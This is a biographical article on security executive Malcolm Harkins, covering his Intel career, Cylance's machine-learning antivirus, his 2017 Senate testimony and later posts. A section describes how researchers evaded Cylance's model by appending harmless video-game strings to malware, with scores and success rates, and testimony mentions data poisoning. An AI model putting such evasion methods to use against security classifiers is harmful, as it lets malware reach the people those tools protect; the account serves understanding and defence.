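# Malcolm Harkins: a security career from Intel to HiddenLayer

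## Intel: from finance to chief security and privacy officer

Malcolm Harkins is a security executive who worked at the chip maker Intel for more than twenty years. He spent roughly the first ten in finance and operations and left as chief security and privacy officer. He has since held security posts at four smaller companies, most recently HiddenLayer, which sells protection for machine-learning models (programs that learn from data how to classify or generate things).

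| Dates | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 (by some counts 1991) to late 2001 | Intel | Business roles in procurement, finance and operations |
| From late 2001 or January 2002 | Intel | Head of Security and Business Continuity |
| By about 2006, until January 2013 | Intel | Chief information security officer |
| January 2013 to June 2015 | Intel | Chief security and privacy officer |
| June 2015 to mid-2019 | Cylance | Chief information security officer; from May 2016 chief security and trust officer |
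| Between mid-2019 and 2021 | Cymatic | Chief security and trust officer |
| From August 2021 | Epiphany Systems | Chief security and trust officer |
| From October 2023 | HiddenLayer | Chief security and trust officer |

Most of these dates are Harkins' own. His book *Managing Risk and Information Security* (Harkins, 2016), which he began while at Intel, gives the dates for the steps from 2002 to 2016. He told the software-security firm ReversingLabs (2025) that he left Cylance in 2019. Mimecast's contributor biography, *Malcolm Harkins*, puts Cymatic after Cylance but gives no year. The Epiphany date comes from Security Magazine's *Malcom Harkins joins Epiphany Systems as CSO* (2021), which gives his title simply as chief security officer.

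A chief information security officer, or CISO, is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's information and computer systems. At Intel the CISO reported to the chief information officer, who ran the company's computing. Much of the CISO's job is choosing controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or respond to security problems, such as a firewall, a scan for malicious software, or a rule that a second person must approve a large payment. Controls cost money and get in people's way, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. On Intel's podcast *Cyber Security Inside*, in 2021, Harkins described the work as laying out choices for the business. Sometimes he made the choice himself, and sometimes the chief executive, a business unit or the board did.

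In securities law, a fact about a listed company is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. There is no fixed threshold, and a loss that would bankrupt a small company may be immaterial to a large one. US companies describe their ongoing risks in an annual report, Form 10-K, and report sudden material events on Form 8-K. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted a rule giving companies four business days to file an 8-K once they judge a cyber incident material. No such rule existed in 2010, when Intel had to decide what to tell its investors about a break-in.

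### Ten years in the business

Harkins earned a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of California, Irvine, and an MBA in finance and accounting from UC Davis. In the 1980s he worked in retail credit, running card operations in Southern California for the May department stores. He told Zero Networks' *The Network Edge* (2022) that his first job at Intel was in procurement, and called himself "a bit of an oddball" among security people for having started there.

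Harkins then held several business posts. As profit and loss manager, he was responsible for the financial results of the group that made flash memory, chips that keep their data when the power is off. In the late 1990s he helped set up an Intel venture in e-commerce hosting, which meant running online shops for other companies. These details come from Foundry's 2026 conference biography, *Malcolm Harkins*, which does not give the order or dates of most of the posts. Versions of the same text have circulated for years.

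The biographies also don't clearly separate the jobs Harkins held before he moved into security from those he held alongside it. Stanford University's security research centre, CISAC, lists managing Enterprise Capabilities, the group that ran Intel's finance and personnel software, among his earlier positions. But IT World Canada interviewed him when he was both CISO and general manager of Enterprise Capabilities, and Harkins told ReversingLabs that he held both jobs around 2006. The group then included a small data science team, which seems to have been his first contact with machine learning at work. His work on compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on honest financial reporting, must also have come after his move into security, since Congress passed the act in 2002.

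Sources also differ on the starting year. CISAC gives 1992. Foundry counts 24 years at Intel, which would mean he started in 1991 if he left in June 2015. Harkins told ReversingLabs in one conversation that he spent 24 years at Intel and that his career in the technology industry began in 1992. According to the book, he had been at Intel for "nearly 10 years" by January 2002, which also points to 1992. The 24-year figure is probably rounded up.

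### From business continuity to chief security and privacy officer

Two worms, programs that copy themselves across a network, spread widely in 2001. Code Red struck in the summer and Nimda in September, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. Harkins says Andy Grove, whom he describes as running Intel at the time, then pressed the company's officers hard to deal with the risk of systems and sites going down. Grove was chairman by then, and Craig Barrett had been chief executive since 1998. The chief information officer called Harkins, wanting someone who understood the business and its risks.

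Harkins has usually said that he took over in late 2001, but the book, written closer to the event, gives the date as January 2002. It also states that he had "no background in technical security" when he was appointed. The new programme, Security and Business Continuity, dealt mainly with availability, or keeping the company's systems running. Its work went beyond computers, and by Harkins' account it was already planning for a pandemic.

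Within months Harkins was arguing for a broader approach. In June 2002 he drew a diagram of a "perfect storm" of risks for the chief information officer and anyone else who would listen. He later judged it essentially accurate, though he updated the version in the book to emphasise geopolitics. In 2003 or 2004 his group began a programme on emerging threats. It sent people to find out what vulnerability researchers were working on before they published, so that Intel could prepare.

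The group learned from wireless networking that its own restrictions could make security worse. Many companies in 2002 kept Wi-Fi out of their offices for fear of eavesdropping. When Intel restricted it, or charged departments extra for a connection, the departments bought their own equipment and ran it insecurely. Intel then installed wireless networks that checked each device and encrypted the traffic, and by 2004 they were throughout the company. Harkins tells a similar story about personal smartphones, which Intel had long barred from company e-mail and began to admit in early 2010. By 2011 he had changed the group's mission from protecting information and minimising disruption to "Protect to Enable", meaning that security should help the business do things safely instead of refusing them.

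He also put effort into training. He told IT World Canada about a staff survey that Intel's personnel department had e-mailed through an outside supplier. Within minutes, administrative assistants were warning that it looked like a targeted attack. The firewall blocked the link, and a furious personnel executive rang to say that the survey was real. Harkins was delighted, and took the episode as "statistical proof" that the money spent on awareness had worked. It does show that staff were alert, but one false alarm cannot show how often they would have caught a real attack.

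None of these accounts gives the date Harkins became CISO, although he held the title by about 2006. The biography in the 2012 edition of his *Managing Risk and Information Security* calls him Intel's first CISO. Later biographies omit that "first" and instead call him Intel's first chief security and privacy officer, a post he took in January 2013. Both can be true because the jobs were different. As CISO he was responsible for Intel's own information, and the new post added the security and privacy of the products and services Intel sold. Harkins describes the new post as one of the first of its kind in corporate America.

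### "No material or significant event"

Harkins says his main goal when he took the security job was to have "no material or significant event". He told ReversingLabs that this was what Grove, the board and the shareholders cared about. He expected that small things would always go wrong, but aimed to bring the chance of a large incident close to zero.

He contrasts this with the goals he hears from other security chiefs. Some aim to comply with a standard, such as the payment card industry's rules for handling card data. Complying lets a company take card payments, but in Harkins' view it does not show that the company has dealt with the risks to itself or its customers. Others aim for a maturity score, which rates how well developed a company's security processes are. Harkins said he didn't know what a target of 3.2 on such a scale meant. He wanted a security goal as black and white as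 revenue, gross margin or net income. If a company met that goal, compliance would follow as a by-product.

Harkins's security goal reflects his finance background. He recalled that at the department stores, revenue was highest when bad debt ran at 2 percent, half of it from customers who couldn't pay and half from fraud. Eliminating fraud would have meant turning away good customers. A security chief who thinks this way will accept regular minor incidents and spend the money on preventing a major one.

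This goal is better than a maturity score in one respect, because it concerns what happens to the company rather than how orderly its procedures are. But it is less clear-cut than Harkins suggests. The company that suffers an incident judges whether it is material. Serious events are also rare, so a few years without one may owe as much to luck as to good controls. "Significant" adds a second threshold, which Harkins did not define in the interview; auditors use the word for weaknesses in financial controls that are less severe than material ones. Materiality also measures harm to investors, although Harkins himself complains that companies weigh the risk to themselves and forget the risk to others. A breach could badly hurt thousands of customers and still be financially minor for Intel, which had revenue of $35.1 billion in 2009.

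It is hard to establish when Harkins first put the goal in these words. According to the book, the 2003 mission statement referred to protecting information assets and minimising business disruption. He was using the wording by 2021 at the latest, when he said in the podcast that a board ought to ask whether the company was exploitable in a way that would cause "material and significant risks".

### The intrusion of January 2010

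Intel discussed the theft of intellectual property in its *Form 10-K* for 2009, filed on February 22, 2010. It wrote that outsiders regularly tried to get into its systems, sometimes for espionage, and that these attempts "are sometimes successful". It then gave one sentence to a "recent and sophisticated incident" in January 2010, around the same time as the one Google had reported.

The reference to Google drew attention. On January 12 Google had announced an attack on its systems, and more than 30 other companies turned out to have been targets too. CRN's *Intel, Like Google, Victim Of 'Sophisticated' January Attack* (2010) reported that there were already rumours that Intel was among them. An Intel spokesperson played down the link, saying "The only connection is timing," and the company would not discuss who was behind the attack on Intel or what information they had taken. Another spokesperson,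 Chuck Mulloy, declined to characterise the attack when Prince asked about it for *Intel Says Cyber-attack Targeted Systems in January* (2010).

Fifteen years later Harkins gave ReversingLabs a fuller and more serious account. His team was midway through investigating an advanced persistent threat, a skilled intruder who stays inside a network, when he saw that it might have a material impact and went to Intel's general counsel. They brought in the company's head of securities law and outside lawyers who specialised in disclosure, and briefed them as the technical work continued, to determine whether Intel was obliged to disclose the incident. Harkins said that it was, and that the company did disclose it.

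The filing confirms the disclosure and its date, but not the reasoning behind it. In that passage, Intel did not call the incident material or say that anything had been stolen. Harkins remembers the disclosure as part of the financial statements, but it appears among the risk factors, many pages earlier. One possible explanation is that the lawyers insisted on the sentence without concluding that this incident was material, because a company that describes theft as only a possibility just after a serious break-in may mislead its investors. That would also explain why Intel's spokespeople treated the incident as one attack among many.

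Harkins tells the story to show that Intel was open about such incidents when other companies were hiding them. He has a point, since the SEC's staff did not issue guidance on disclosing cyber incidents until October 2011. But his own goal was a near-zero chance of a material event, and he went to the general counsel because this intrusion might be one. Whether Intel missed that goal or only came close to missing it depends on what the intruders took, which the company did not disclose at the time. Intel may not have fully known, since it conceded in the same passage of its filing that it might be unaware of an incident "or its magnitude and effects". A goal that counts only known events cannot account for that possibility.

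### The McAfee update of April 21, 2010

Three months after the break-in, a routine McAfee antivirus update disrupted Intel. McAfee's software ran on many corporate computers, and the update mistook svchost.exe, a file Windows XP needed to run properly, for a virus. As InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* explains, the antivirus program tried to remove the file and sent the machines into endless restarts. They also lost their network connections, so technicians had to go from desk to desk to fix them.

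Harkins, the only source for the count, says that the update disabled 26,562 Intel machines but did the company no material harm. That day, the Associated Press reported only that Intel "appeared to be one of the victims", in a story carried by The Washington Times (2010). It relied on employees' posts on Twitter because Intel had not returned its calls. Two days later, AFP's *McAfee* (2010) quoted Rob Enderle, a technology analyst who had been at Intel's headquarters for an afternoon of meetings when laptops began crashing around him. He said the update "pretty much took Intel down today".

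A figure of that size fits what Enderle saw. Intel had 79,800 employees at the end of 2009, so 26,562 machines would be about one for every three employees. The figure is also compatible with Harkins' claim about harm. A day of disabled laptops mostly delays sales, and even losing a whole day's sales, which averaged about $96 million in 2009, would have cost Intel less than 0.3 percent of the year's revenue.

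An interruption at Intel's factories can ruin chips that have been weeks in the making. The website Bright Side of News, citing unnamed sources at three Intel facilities, reported that the company had shut down most of its servers and internet phones and that some chip plants had stopped. It also reported rumours of trouble at plants in Oregon and Costa Rica. The evidence is weak, because the story survives in a repost, DV Hardware's *Faulty McAfee update may have disrupted chip production* (2010), and Intel's annual report lists Costa Rica as a site for assembling and testing chips, not for making the wafers that were supposedly at risk. But the story can't be ruled out, because Harkins said on the Intel podcast that factory systems are partly isolated from the office network but usually keep some connection to it so that orders and stock figures can pass between them.

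If his account is right, his goal allows for days like April 21, when thousands of people could not work but nothing happened that an investor would need to know. A control also failed that day. McAfee said, according to AFP, that a recent change to its quality checks had let the faulty file through. Harkins warns more generally in his book that a control against one risk may create another.

On August 18, 2010, Intel signed an agreement to buy McAfee, according to the European Commission's merger decision. Harkins stayed at Intel until June 2015, when he left for Cylance, a smaller firm that sold antivirus software built on machine learning.

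## Cylance: selling AI as a defence, then seeing it bypassed

Stuart McClure, a former chief technology officer of McAfee, and Ryan Permeh, its former chief scientist, founded Cylance in California in 2012. Their main antivirus product was CylancePROTECT. Harkins joined as chief information security officer, according to MetroMBA's *UC Davis Graduate School of Management Alum Earns Cybersecurity Innovation Award*.

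His book dates his move to chief security and trust officer to May 2016, but Cylance (2016) announced it on July 22, along with a new Office of Security and Trust. Harkins reported to McClure, the chief executive. He ran the company's computing, internal security and privacy policy, and was also responsible for talking to security chiefs at other organizations, regulators and other outsiders about cyber risk. The company had more than 1,000 customers by then and had recently raised $100 million. His outreach overlapped with selling, which is relevant to what he told Congress.

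BlackBerry announced on November 16, 2018 that it would buy Cylance. *BlackBerry Will Buy Cybersecurity Firm Cylance for $1.4 Billion* (Reisinger, 2018) gives the price as $1.4 billion in cash plus an undisclosed sum for staff incentives. The purchase closed on February 21, 2019, according to MobileSyrup's *BlackBerry completes acquisition of AI cybersecurity company Cylance* (2019), though Harkins has since said it closed in March. His profile on The Org lists him as leaving in June 2019 and starting at Cymatic in July.

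### How the antivirus worked

Older antivirus products depend mainly on signatures, which are fingerprints of known malicious files. The vendor analyses a sample, writes a signature and sends it to every customer, whose computers then compare each file with the signatures they have received. New malware gets through until that work is done. Harkins liked to say that the method needed a "sacrificial lamb", a first victim whose infection supplies the sample. Attackers can also alter a known file just enough that it no longer matches. The constant updates are also risky, as Intel found in April 2010.

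Cylance trained a model instead. In training, a program receives many files, each labelled malicious or harmless, and adjusts itself until its own answers mostly match the labels. Harkins explained the idea to senators using the sum 1+1=2. An ordinary program is given 1+1 and a rule written by a person, and returns 2, whereas a machine-learning program is given both 1+1 and 2, and works out the rule.

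When a new file reached a customer's computer, the software extracted its features, which are measurable properties such as the pieces of text inside it. A neural network then combined the features into a single score, from -1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless. If the score was low enough, the software blocked the file before it could run. Harkins said that all this took milliseconds.

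Such a model can catch new malware as long as it resembles the malware in the training data. It also needs fewer updates and, according to Cylance, a fraction of the computing power that other products used. That suited Harkins, who had long complained of control friction, his term for the delay and inconvenience that a control imposes on users and the business. He gave the Senate the example of someone who turns on a computer for an urgent task and groans on finding it tied up by a virus scan for half an hour.

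His best evidence that the product worked came from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, which had lost 21.5 million records to intruders. Cylance's software found more than 2,000 pieces of malware there in under ten days, on a network of over 10,000 machines. A House committee concluded in 2016 that the agency would have prevented or reduced the damage had it deployed the product sooner. This is good evidence that Cylance caught things other tools missed. But the intruders had probably prepared for the products the agency already used, and the case is weak evidence of how Cylance would do against someone who had studied it.

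### The Senate hearing of March 22, 2017

The Senate Commerce Committee called Harkins to a hearing on emerging technologies and cybersecurity, along with a former Pentagon official and witnesses from IBM, Intel and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Harkins (2017), in *Written Statement for the Record of Malcolm Harkins*, started from a common formula in which risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. He argued that a company can do little about who attacks it, so it can mainly change its vulnerability, which depends on its controls. People ask who carried out a break-in, but Harkins wanted them to ask which control had failed or was missing, and who had made that control.

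That led him to blame his own industry. He wrote that the security industry "sells controls that fail, and do so repeatedly". He listed Sony, Home Depot, Yahoo, Target and others, and said that each had relied on a security provider that failed to stop the attack. This was an unusual thing for a vendor to tell Congress, and his demand that makers answer for their products is reasonable. But the list can't show how often products fail, because it includes only companies that were breached, and attacks that an antivirus program stops don't make the news.

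Harkins then wrote in the statement that the right design could do much better and achieve "real prevention for 99% or more of risks that could occur", including malicious code that nobody had seen before. He cited no test for the figure, and a few lines later he described the remainder as "less than 1% of malware" rather than of risks. Running malware was only one of the three main targets of attack he named, so a product that stopped 99 percent of malware would not have stopped 99 percent of risks. The other two were stolen login details and floods of traffic that knock a service offline, and he expected AI to help with those in the future.

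A more serious problem with any such percentage is that it describes malware written by people who were not trying to beat that particular detector, or had not yet worked out how. In the statement, Harkins raised a similar concern only about competitors' older products, warning that attackers could keep changing their techniques to get past them. He said Cylance's products offered "future-proof" prediction. He did acknowledge that AI, like any software, could do harm if poor design let it run malicious code, but he did not mention adversarial attacks, which are inputs or series of queries designed to make a model err or reveal how it works.

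Grobman (2017), the witness from Intel and chief technology officer of its security group, contrasted security with weather forecasting in his written testimony, *Statement for the Record of Steven Grobman*. Forecasters have become much better at predicting where a hurricane will land, and water doesn't change the way it evaporates in response. In security, an attacker is trying to make the algorithm fail. Grobman added that every new defence becomes less effective once enough customers use it to make it worth an attacker's while to find a way round. He expected the same of AI, and wrote that there was never a "silver bullet". The techniques his group was tracking included machine-learning poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and tricks that force defenders to recalibrate their models.

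Grobman had a commercial reason to play down Cylance's approach. His group was about to become an independent McAfee again, and McAfee was the kind of established antivirus company that Harkins was criticising. But Grobman mentioned that his group had launched its own AI-based detector, so his warning applied to that product too.

The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *The Promises and Perils of Emerging Technologies for Cybersecurity* (2018), shows that the subject came up again near the end of the session, when Senator Ted Cruz asked about an attacker who changes an AI system's decisions by altering the data it relies on, without anyone noticing. Grobman answered that attackers would try to poison the models and would send floods of false alarms to wear down responders. Harkins described two ways of getting at the data. An intruder might take control of the system through malicious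 code, which should be prevented by stopping such code from running. An insider, or someone with a stolen identity, might also change the data, which called for better authentication and checks on the data afterwards. He also thought blockchain, a shared ledger that resists later changes, could protect critical data.

That is a sensible answer about tampering inside a company's own systems, and Cruz had asked about altered data. But it leaves out attackers who poison a model without breaking in, by planting misleading examples where its makers will collect them. These measures also don't stop evasion, in which an attacker leaves the training data alone and disguises the file that the finished model has to judge. Cruz did not ask about evasion, though Grobman had raised it in his opening remarks.

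Harkins returned to prevention in most of his other answers. When asked about a projected shortage of 1.5 million cybersecurity workers, he said most of those jobs existed to detect and respond to problems that better technology would have prevented. He said small businesses, many of which he placed below a "security poverty line", needed products that stop malicious code before it runs. In written answers after the hearing, he complained that some compliance rules still required signature updates, which he called 20-year-old technology. Each point has some merit, but each was also an argument for buying Cylance's products.

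He was more careful when Senator Edward Markey proposed a star rating for the security of connected devices. Harkins liked the idea, and said Intel had floated something similar while he was there. But he warned that a rating might deteriorate as technology changed, and asked how anyone would keep it up to date. A figure of 99 percent could go out of date in the same way. In later written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, he nevertheless called the product "future-proof" again. He also set out two duties that would soon matter to Cylance: the maker of a technology should be able to fix a flaw effectively once it is found, and whoever finds the flaw should disclose it responsibly.

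### The bypass of July 18, 2019

On July 18, 2019, Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published "Cylance, I Kill You!", a blog post by Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini. They had found a way to make CylancePROTECT accept malware as harmless. Ashkenazy said the analysis, bypass and writing took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They chose Cylance's product because it relied almost entirely on AI, was well known and was easy to download. Ashkenazy said they mainly wanted to challenge the belief that AI was a "silver bullet", a phrase Grobman had used two years earlier.

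The two studied the product's logs, read patents, followed public talks and took the software apart. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, they found that the model was strongly biased in favour of one popular video game, which they did not name. When they added harmless text from the game to a malicious file, its score rose sharply, though the file still worked as before. The score for Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, rose from -852 to +999, one point short of the best possible score.

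The bias apparently came from an exception that Cylance had made for the game, perhaps because the antivirus kept mistaking it for malware. If so, Cylance introduced the weakness while trying to prevent false alarms, which vendors have good reason to fear, as McAfee's faulty update had shown.

Sources differ on how often the bypass worked. Skylight reported success with all ten of the top malware programs for May 2019 and with close to 90 percent of a larger set of 384. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, put the rate at 84 percent. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from a group that tracks software flaws, put it at roughly 85 percent and reported that Cylance's internal tests had found a rate of 50 percent.

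The three higher figures probably all come from Skylight's tests. Cylance's figure is harder to trace because the notice doesn't describe the files behind it. CERT thought the difference hardly mattered, because an attacker would need little effort to find a bypass at either rate. Even by Cylance's own count, half the attempts succeeded. The promise of 99 percent concerned malware in general, so these results don't disprove it, but they do show how little assurance it gave against files altered to fool the model.

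Cylance confirmed the problem on the day of publication. On July 21 it announced that it had fixed the scoring it ran on its own servers and would send new software to customers' computers over the next few days. The company said it had added checks for tampering to the part of the software that reads files, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

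Cylance also objected to Skylight's description, saying the technique was "not a universal bypass" but got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. That correction is fair as far as it goes, because Skylight's own tests did not succeed with every file. Cylance further argued that machine learning was still the most effective tool against malware and that nearly every security vendor had adopted it. Skylight's researchers, Ashkenazy and Zini, wanted vendors to keep machine learning, but to use it mainly for unknown files and check its verdicts with older methods. They admitted that a hybrid product would need more updates and more computing power, which would take away much of what made Cylance attractive to customers.

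Skylight had given Cylance no warning before it published. Ashkenazy said that he and Zini did not consider their discovery a software vulnerability, and that they gave the company the technical details afterwards. Loeb called the lack of warning "completely irresponsible". Skylight fell short of the standard that Harkins had given the Senate, since customers were exposed for at least three days while anyone could read about the method. The short delay counts in Cylance's favour under Harkins's other standard, that a maker must be able to respond.

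It is less certain whether the response was enough. Cylance told CERT that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT expected the patch to block the specific text Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but could not tell whether other easy methods would still work. It saw the flaw as an instance of a common weakness in machine-learning models, which can rely too heavily on a few details of their input. It thought the remaining features "almost certainly" gave an attacker enough room to deceive the model. CERT based this on successful attacks against similar models in face recognition and self-driving cars, and conceded that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made deception harder.

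The CERT Coordination Center therefore advised customers to install the patch and keep another layer of detection, for example on the mail server or at the edge of the network. It advised developers of security products to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with the published toolkits for generating adversarial inputs. The signatures that Harkins had presented to the Senate as a failing technology were still useful, because a file padded to evade the model may still match a rule that looks for one specific piece of malicious code.

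### Harkins' account in 2025

Harkins oversaw product security at Cylance until he left, a few weeks before Skylight published, so the product that Skylight bypassed was largely unchanged since he left. In his 2025 interview with ReversingLabs, he said that the company had in essence suffered a breach, and he used the term "universal bypass", which Cylance had rejected at the time.

He also called it one of the first publicly known inference attacks on AI, meaning that outsiders used the model's responses to work out how it behaved. He said the researchers inferred the model's weights, did some reverse engineering and then built the bypass. The 2019 reports put more emphasis on the reverse engineering, and CERT described recovering the model's features, not its weights. "Inference attack" describes at most how Skylight learned about the model; its later changes to the malware were evasion.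 "Breach" is also imprecise, because nothing in the reports suggests that anyone entered Cylance's own systems.

More importantly, Harkins said in the interview that "we always knew" the usual controls did not directly protect the models. The company had judged its testing, validation and other measures to be reasonable protection, because attacks on models were possible but nobody had seen one in practice. This was a normal way to weigh a risk, and close to how he had worked at Intel, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "future-proof". If "always" goes back as far as March 2017, Harkins testified to senators at a hearing on the perils of new technology without mentioning a weakness he knew about.

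Later in the same conversation, Harkins himself pointed out another flaw in the reasoning. A company that has no way to detect attacks on its models cannot know that none are taking place. Cylance learned of this one because the people who found it wanted publicity, which a criminal would have avoided.

Harkins said that the bypass led BlackBerry to spend significant money and effort and to lose some customers' trust, some contract renewals and some revenue. He gave no figures. He also recalled that the repair took months, although a patch arrived in three days. Ashkenazy had told SearchSecurity that a quick fix was possible, but that removing the underlying bias would mean choosing new features, retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. Harkins had already moved to Cymatic and watched the repair from outside. Some of the people who worked on it later founded HiddenLayer.

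## Cymatic, Epiphany Systems and work as author, teacher and adviser

After Cylance, Harkins joined Cymatic, a much smaller start-up in Raleigh, North Carolina. Cymatic announced his appointment as chief security and trust officer on July 31, 2019, thirteen days after Skylight published its bypass. The company had just raised $4.5 million in seed money from private investors.

Cymatic sold protection for web applications, such as online shops. Site owners added a snippet of code that ran in each visitor's browser, used machine learning to judge the visitor's behavior, and blocked apparent threats. By the time Help Net Security published *Cymatic selects security experts for advisory roles*, the company was promising that a single line of JavaScript would do all this without inconveniencing users. Stuart McClure, Cylance's co-founder, joined Cymatic's advisory board in October 2020.

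Harkins said he would look after the company's internal health and be "a catalyst to change the industry that has failed its customers in many ways". The second task, which he pursued through talks and podcasts, is better documented. He left in April 2021, according to The Org.

He joined Epiphany Systems that August. Most companies practice vulnerability management, which means scanning their computers for known flaws and patching the most severe first. Harkins told Security Magazine that he wanted to replace it with "exploitability management", which looks at how an attacker could link weaknesses together. Under this approach, a minor flaw on a receptionist's computer may be urgent if the machine also stores an administrator's password, and a severe flaw on an isolated machine can wait. The company expected him to help it expand abroad, but little else is known about his two years there.

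### *Protect to Enable*

Harkins was still running security at Intel when the first edition of *Managing Risk and Information Security* came out in December 2012, in print and as a free download. Its subtitle, *Protect to Enable*, was his group's mission statement. Ben Rothke, who reviewed the book for the RSA Conference, a large security trade show, took its central claim to be that compromise is inevitable, so a company has to manage its risks and survive break-ins. The company should also treat people and information, rather than the edge of its network, as the boundary to defend, and plan for privacy and regulation from the start. Rothke liked the book but noted that it offers no single solution.

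The book is for managers, and much of it is about how people misjudge risk. The second edition, published in August 2016, is meant to help readers reconcile the different views of risk within a company. Harkins also expanded his "irrefutable laws" of information risk from six to nine. The ninth is that a company's obligation to do the right thing grows with its digital opportunities.

His emphasis changed between the first edition and his 2017 Senate testimony, in which he said that *attempts* at compromise were inevitable but that good design could prevent nearly all of them from succeeding. The second edition, published a year after he joined Cylance, introduced a way of sorting controls that favours prevention.

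### The 9 Box of Controls

Harkins explained this framework, the 9 Box of Controls, in his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee. One axis gives the type of control. Prevention removes a weakness or stops an attack before it does harm, detection finds something malicious that is already inside, and response deals with it afterwards. The other axis runs from automated controls, which machines operate alone, through semi-automated ones to manual ones. Risk rises from prevention to response, and cost rises from automated to manual. Here is the grid filled in for malicious e-mail attachments:

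| | Prevention | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | Employee phones the sender before opening a file | Employee notices odd behaviour and reports it | Technician cleans the computer by hand |
| **Semi-automated** | Filter holds doubtful files until a person releases them | Software raises an alert and an analyst checks it | Analyst approves cutting off the computer and software does it |
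| **Automated** | Filter blocks the file before delivery | Software identifies the infection | Software cuts off and restores the computer |

Harkins wants companies to "shift left and shift down", towards automated prevention. The phone call in the top left corner shows why. He used that example on Intel's podcast, pointing out that people use computers by clicking on and opening things. If 1,000 employees each received two unexpected attachments a day and spent three minutes checking each one, the company would lose 100 working hours daily. Moving the control down to an automated filter would save most of those hours in exchange for a subscription fee.

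Moving it to the right instead, so that software looks for infections after people have opened the file, would also spare them the phone calls. But the attacker would be inside for a while, and the damage would depend on how quickly the company noticed and contained the intrusion.

Control friction is the third dimension. Employees who tire of phoning will stop, or will exchange files through private accounts that the security team can't see. The team then can't prevent an infection and will struggle to detect one, so often it can only respond. A control that looks strict can therefore push a company towards the most dangerous side of the grid. Harkins had learned a similar lesson from his experience with Wi-Fi at Intel.

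The grid is useful for examining where a security budget goes, which is how Harkins says his peers use it. It is less useful for choosing a product, because a control's box shows its type but not how well it works. CylancePROTECT belonged in the corner Harkins favours, yet Skylight still got malware past it. The McAfee update that disabled thousands of Intel's computers was also part of an automated control. Automation is not always cheaper either, since a firm that makes one large payment a month can have a second person approve it at almost no cost.

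### The Z-shaped security chief

Harkins also thought the security chief choosing the controls should be "Z-shaped". A design company had popularised the "T-shaped" technologist, who combines a broad understanding of business with deep technical skill. In Harkins's version, the top bar of the Z is breadth in business, the bottom bar is breadth in technology, and the diagonal joining them is depth in risk, security, controls and compliance.

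A Z-shaped chief can discuss profit margins with the board and software with engineers, and can see how a decision in one area creates a risk in the other. Harkins applied the same test to people who want to sit on boards. He warned that the chief executive of a security company may never have run security, and that a security specialist with no grasp of business would not fit on a board. He also thought too little was expected of boards. Directors who are lawyers have to understand a profit and loss statement, so in his view directors without a technical background should learn what an advanced persistent threat is.

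The model suits Harkins, who came to security from finance, and it may undervalue deep technical knowledge, which is part of the T but not the Z. He had only the business part of the Z when Intel appointed him. His career suggests that a company can hire someone with one part of the Z and let them learn the rest, as long as technical staff fill the gap in the meantime.

He has taught at the CIO Institute of UCLA's Anderson School of Management, and in 2009 he was an adjunct faculty member at Susquehanna University in Pennsylvania. According to Foundry, he also coaches security chiefs and others who work in information risk. In 2019 he was due to lead a web series for them on subjects such as making a business case for security.

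### The Federal Trade Commission hearing

Harkins' biographies say that he testified at hearings on data security held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. The transcript, FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), shows that he was one of six panellists who spent the morning of December 12, 2018, discussing security assessments, using invented companies as examples. In a security assessment, a company has someone examine its defences. Harkins was still at Cylance at the time.

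The first invented company was a ten-year-old firm that rented out pets and had just hired its first security chief. Companies often begin with a penetration test, in which a hired expert tries to break in. Harkins would first have looked for intruders already inside, because nobody had been guarding the company. He also advised companies to change assessors from time to time, because each has blind spots, and to ask whether an assessor earns more when the client's problems continue. Carolyn Holcomb of the accounting firm PwC replied that professional standards, internal reviews and the threat of losing a licence keep assessors honest.

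To show how companies overlook the risk to their customers, Harkins recalled someone in the fast-food business whose board took no interest in cyber risk. The security staff had been talking to the board about payment card rules. Harkins asked who was protecting the food safety data, which restaurants use to check that their meat is good, and pointed out that tampering with it could kill customers. By his account, that got the board's attention.

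The panel disagreed more over a company that finds serious flaws when it is short of money. Wendy Nather of Duo Security, who had been the first security chief at more than one organisation, gave the example of a company whose security programme costs $1 million a year. If it suffers a $500,000 breach in the second year, it would have saved money by doing nothing. She added that nobody could say whether small companies could afford the security that experts recommended. Harkins answered that "innovation comes through starvation" and that such a company should look for money in the controls it already has, some of which probably slow its computers and its business. That is good advice for a company with many old security products, but it doesn't help one that never bought any. Nather's calculation also still holds unless the company counts the harm to its customers as well, as Harkins wanted.

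### Think tanks and the CISA task force

Harkins has been a fellow of the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology (ICIT) since at least 2016. ICIT is a think tank that describes itself as non-partisan and advises Congress and federal agencies on cybersecurity. It published his 2019 essay on the economics of the security industry.

In 2023 Harkins joined a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan research organisation in Washington. CSIS (2023) announced the six members on July 24 and listed Harkins under Epiphany. The task force was to guide a study of the security services that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides to other agencies, and of what those agencies would need in three to five years. CISA leads the defence of the networks of more than 100 civilian federal agencies. Gray Space Strategies, a private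 firm, paid for the work.

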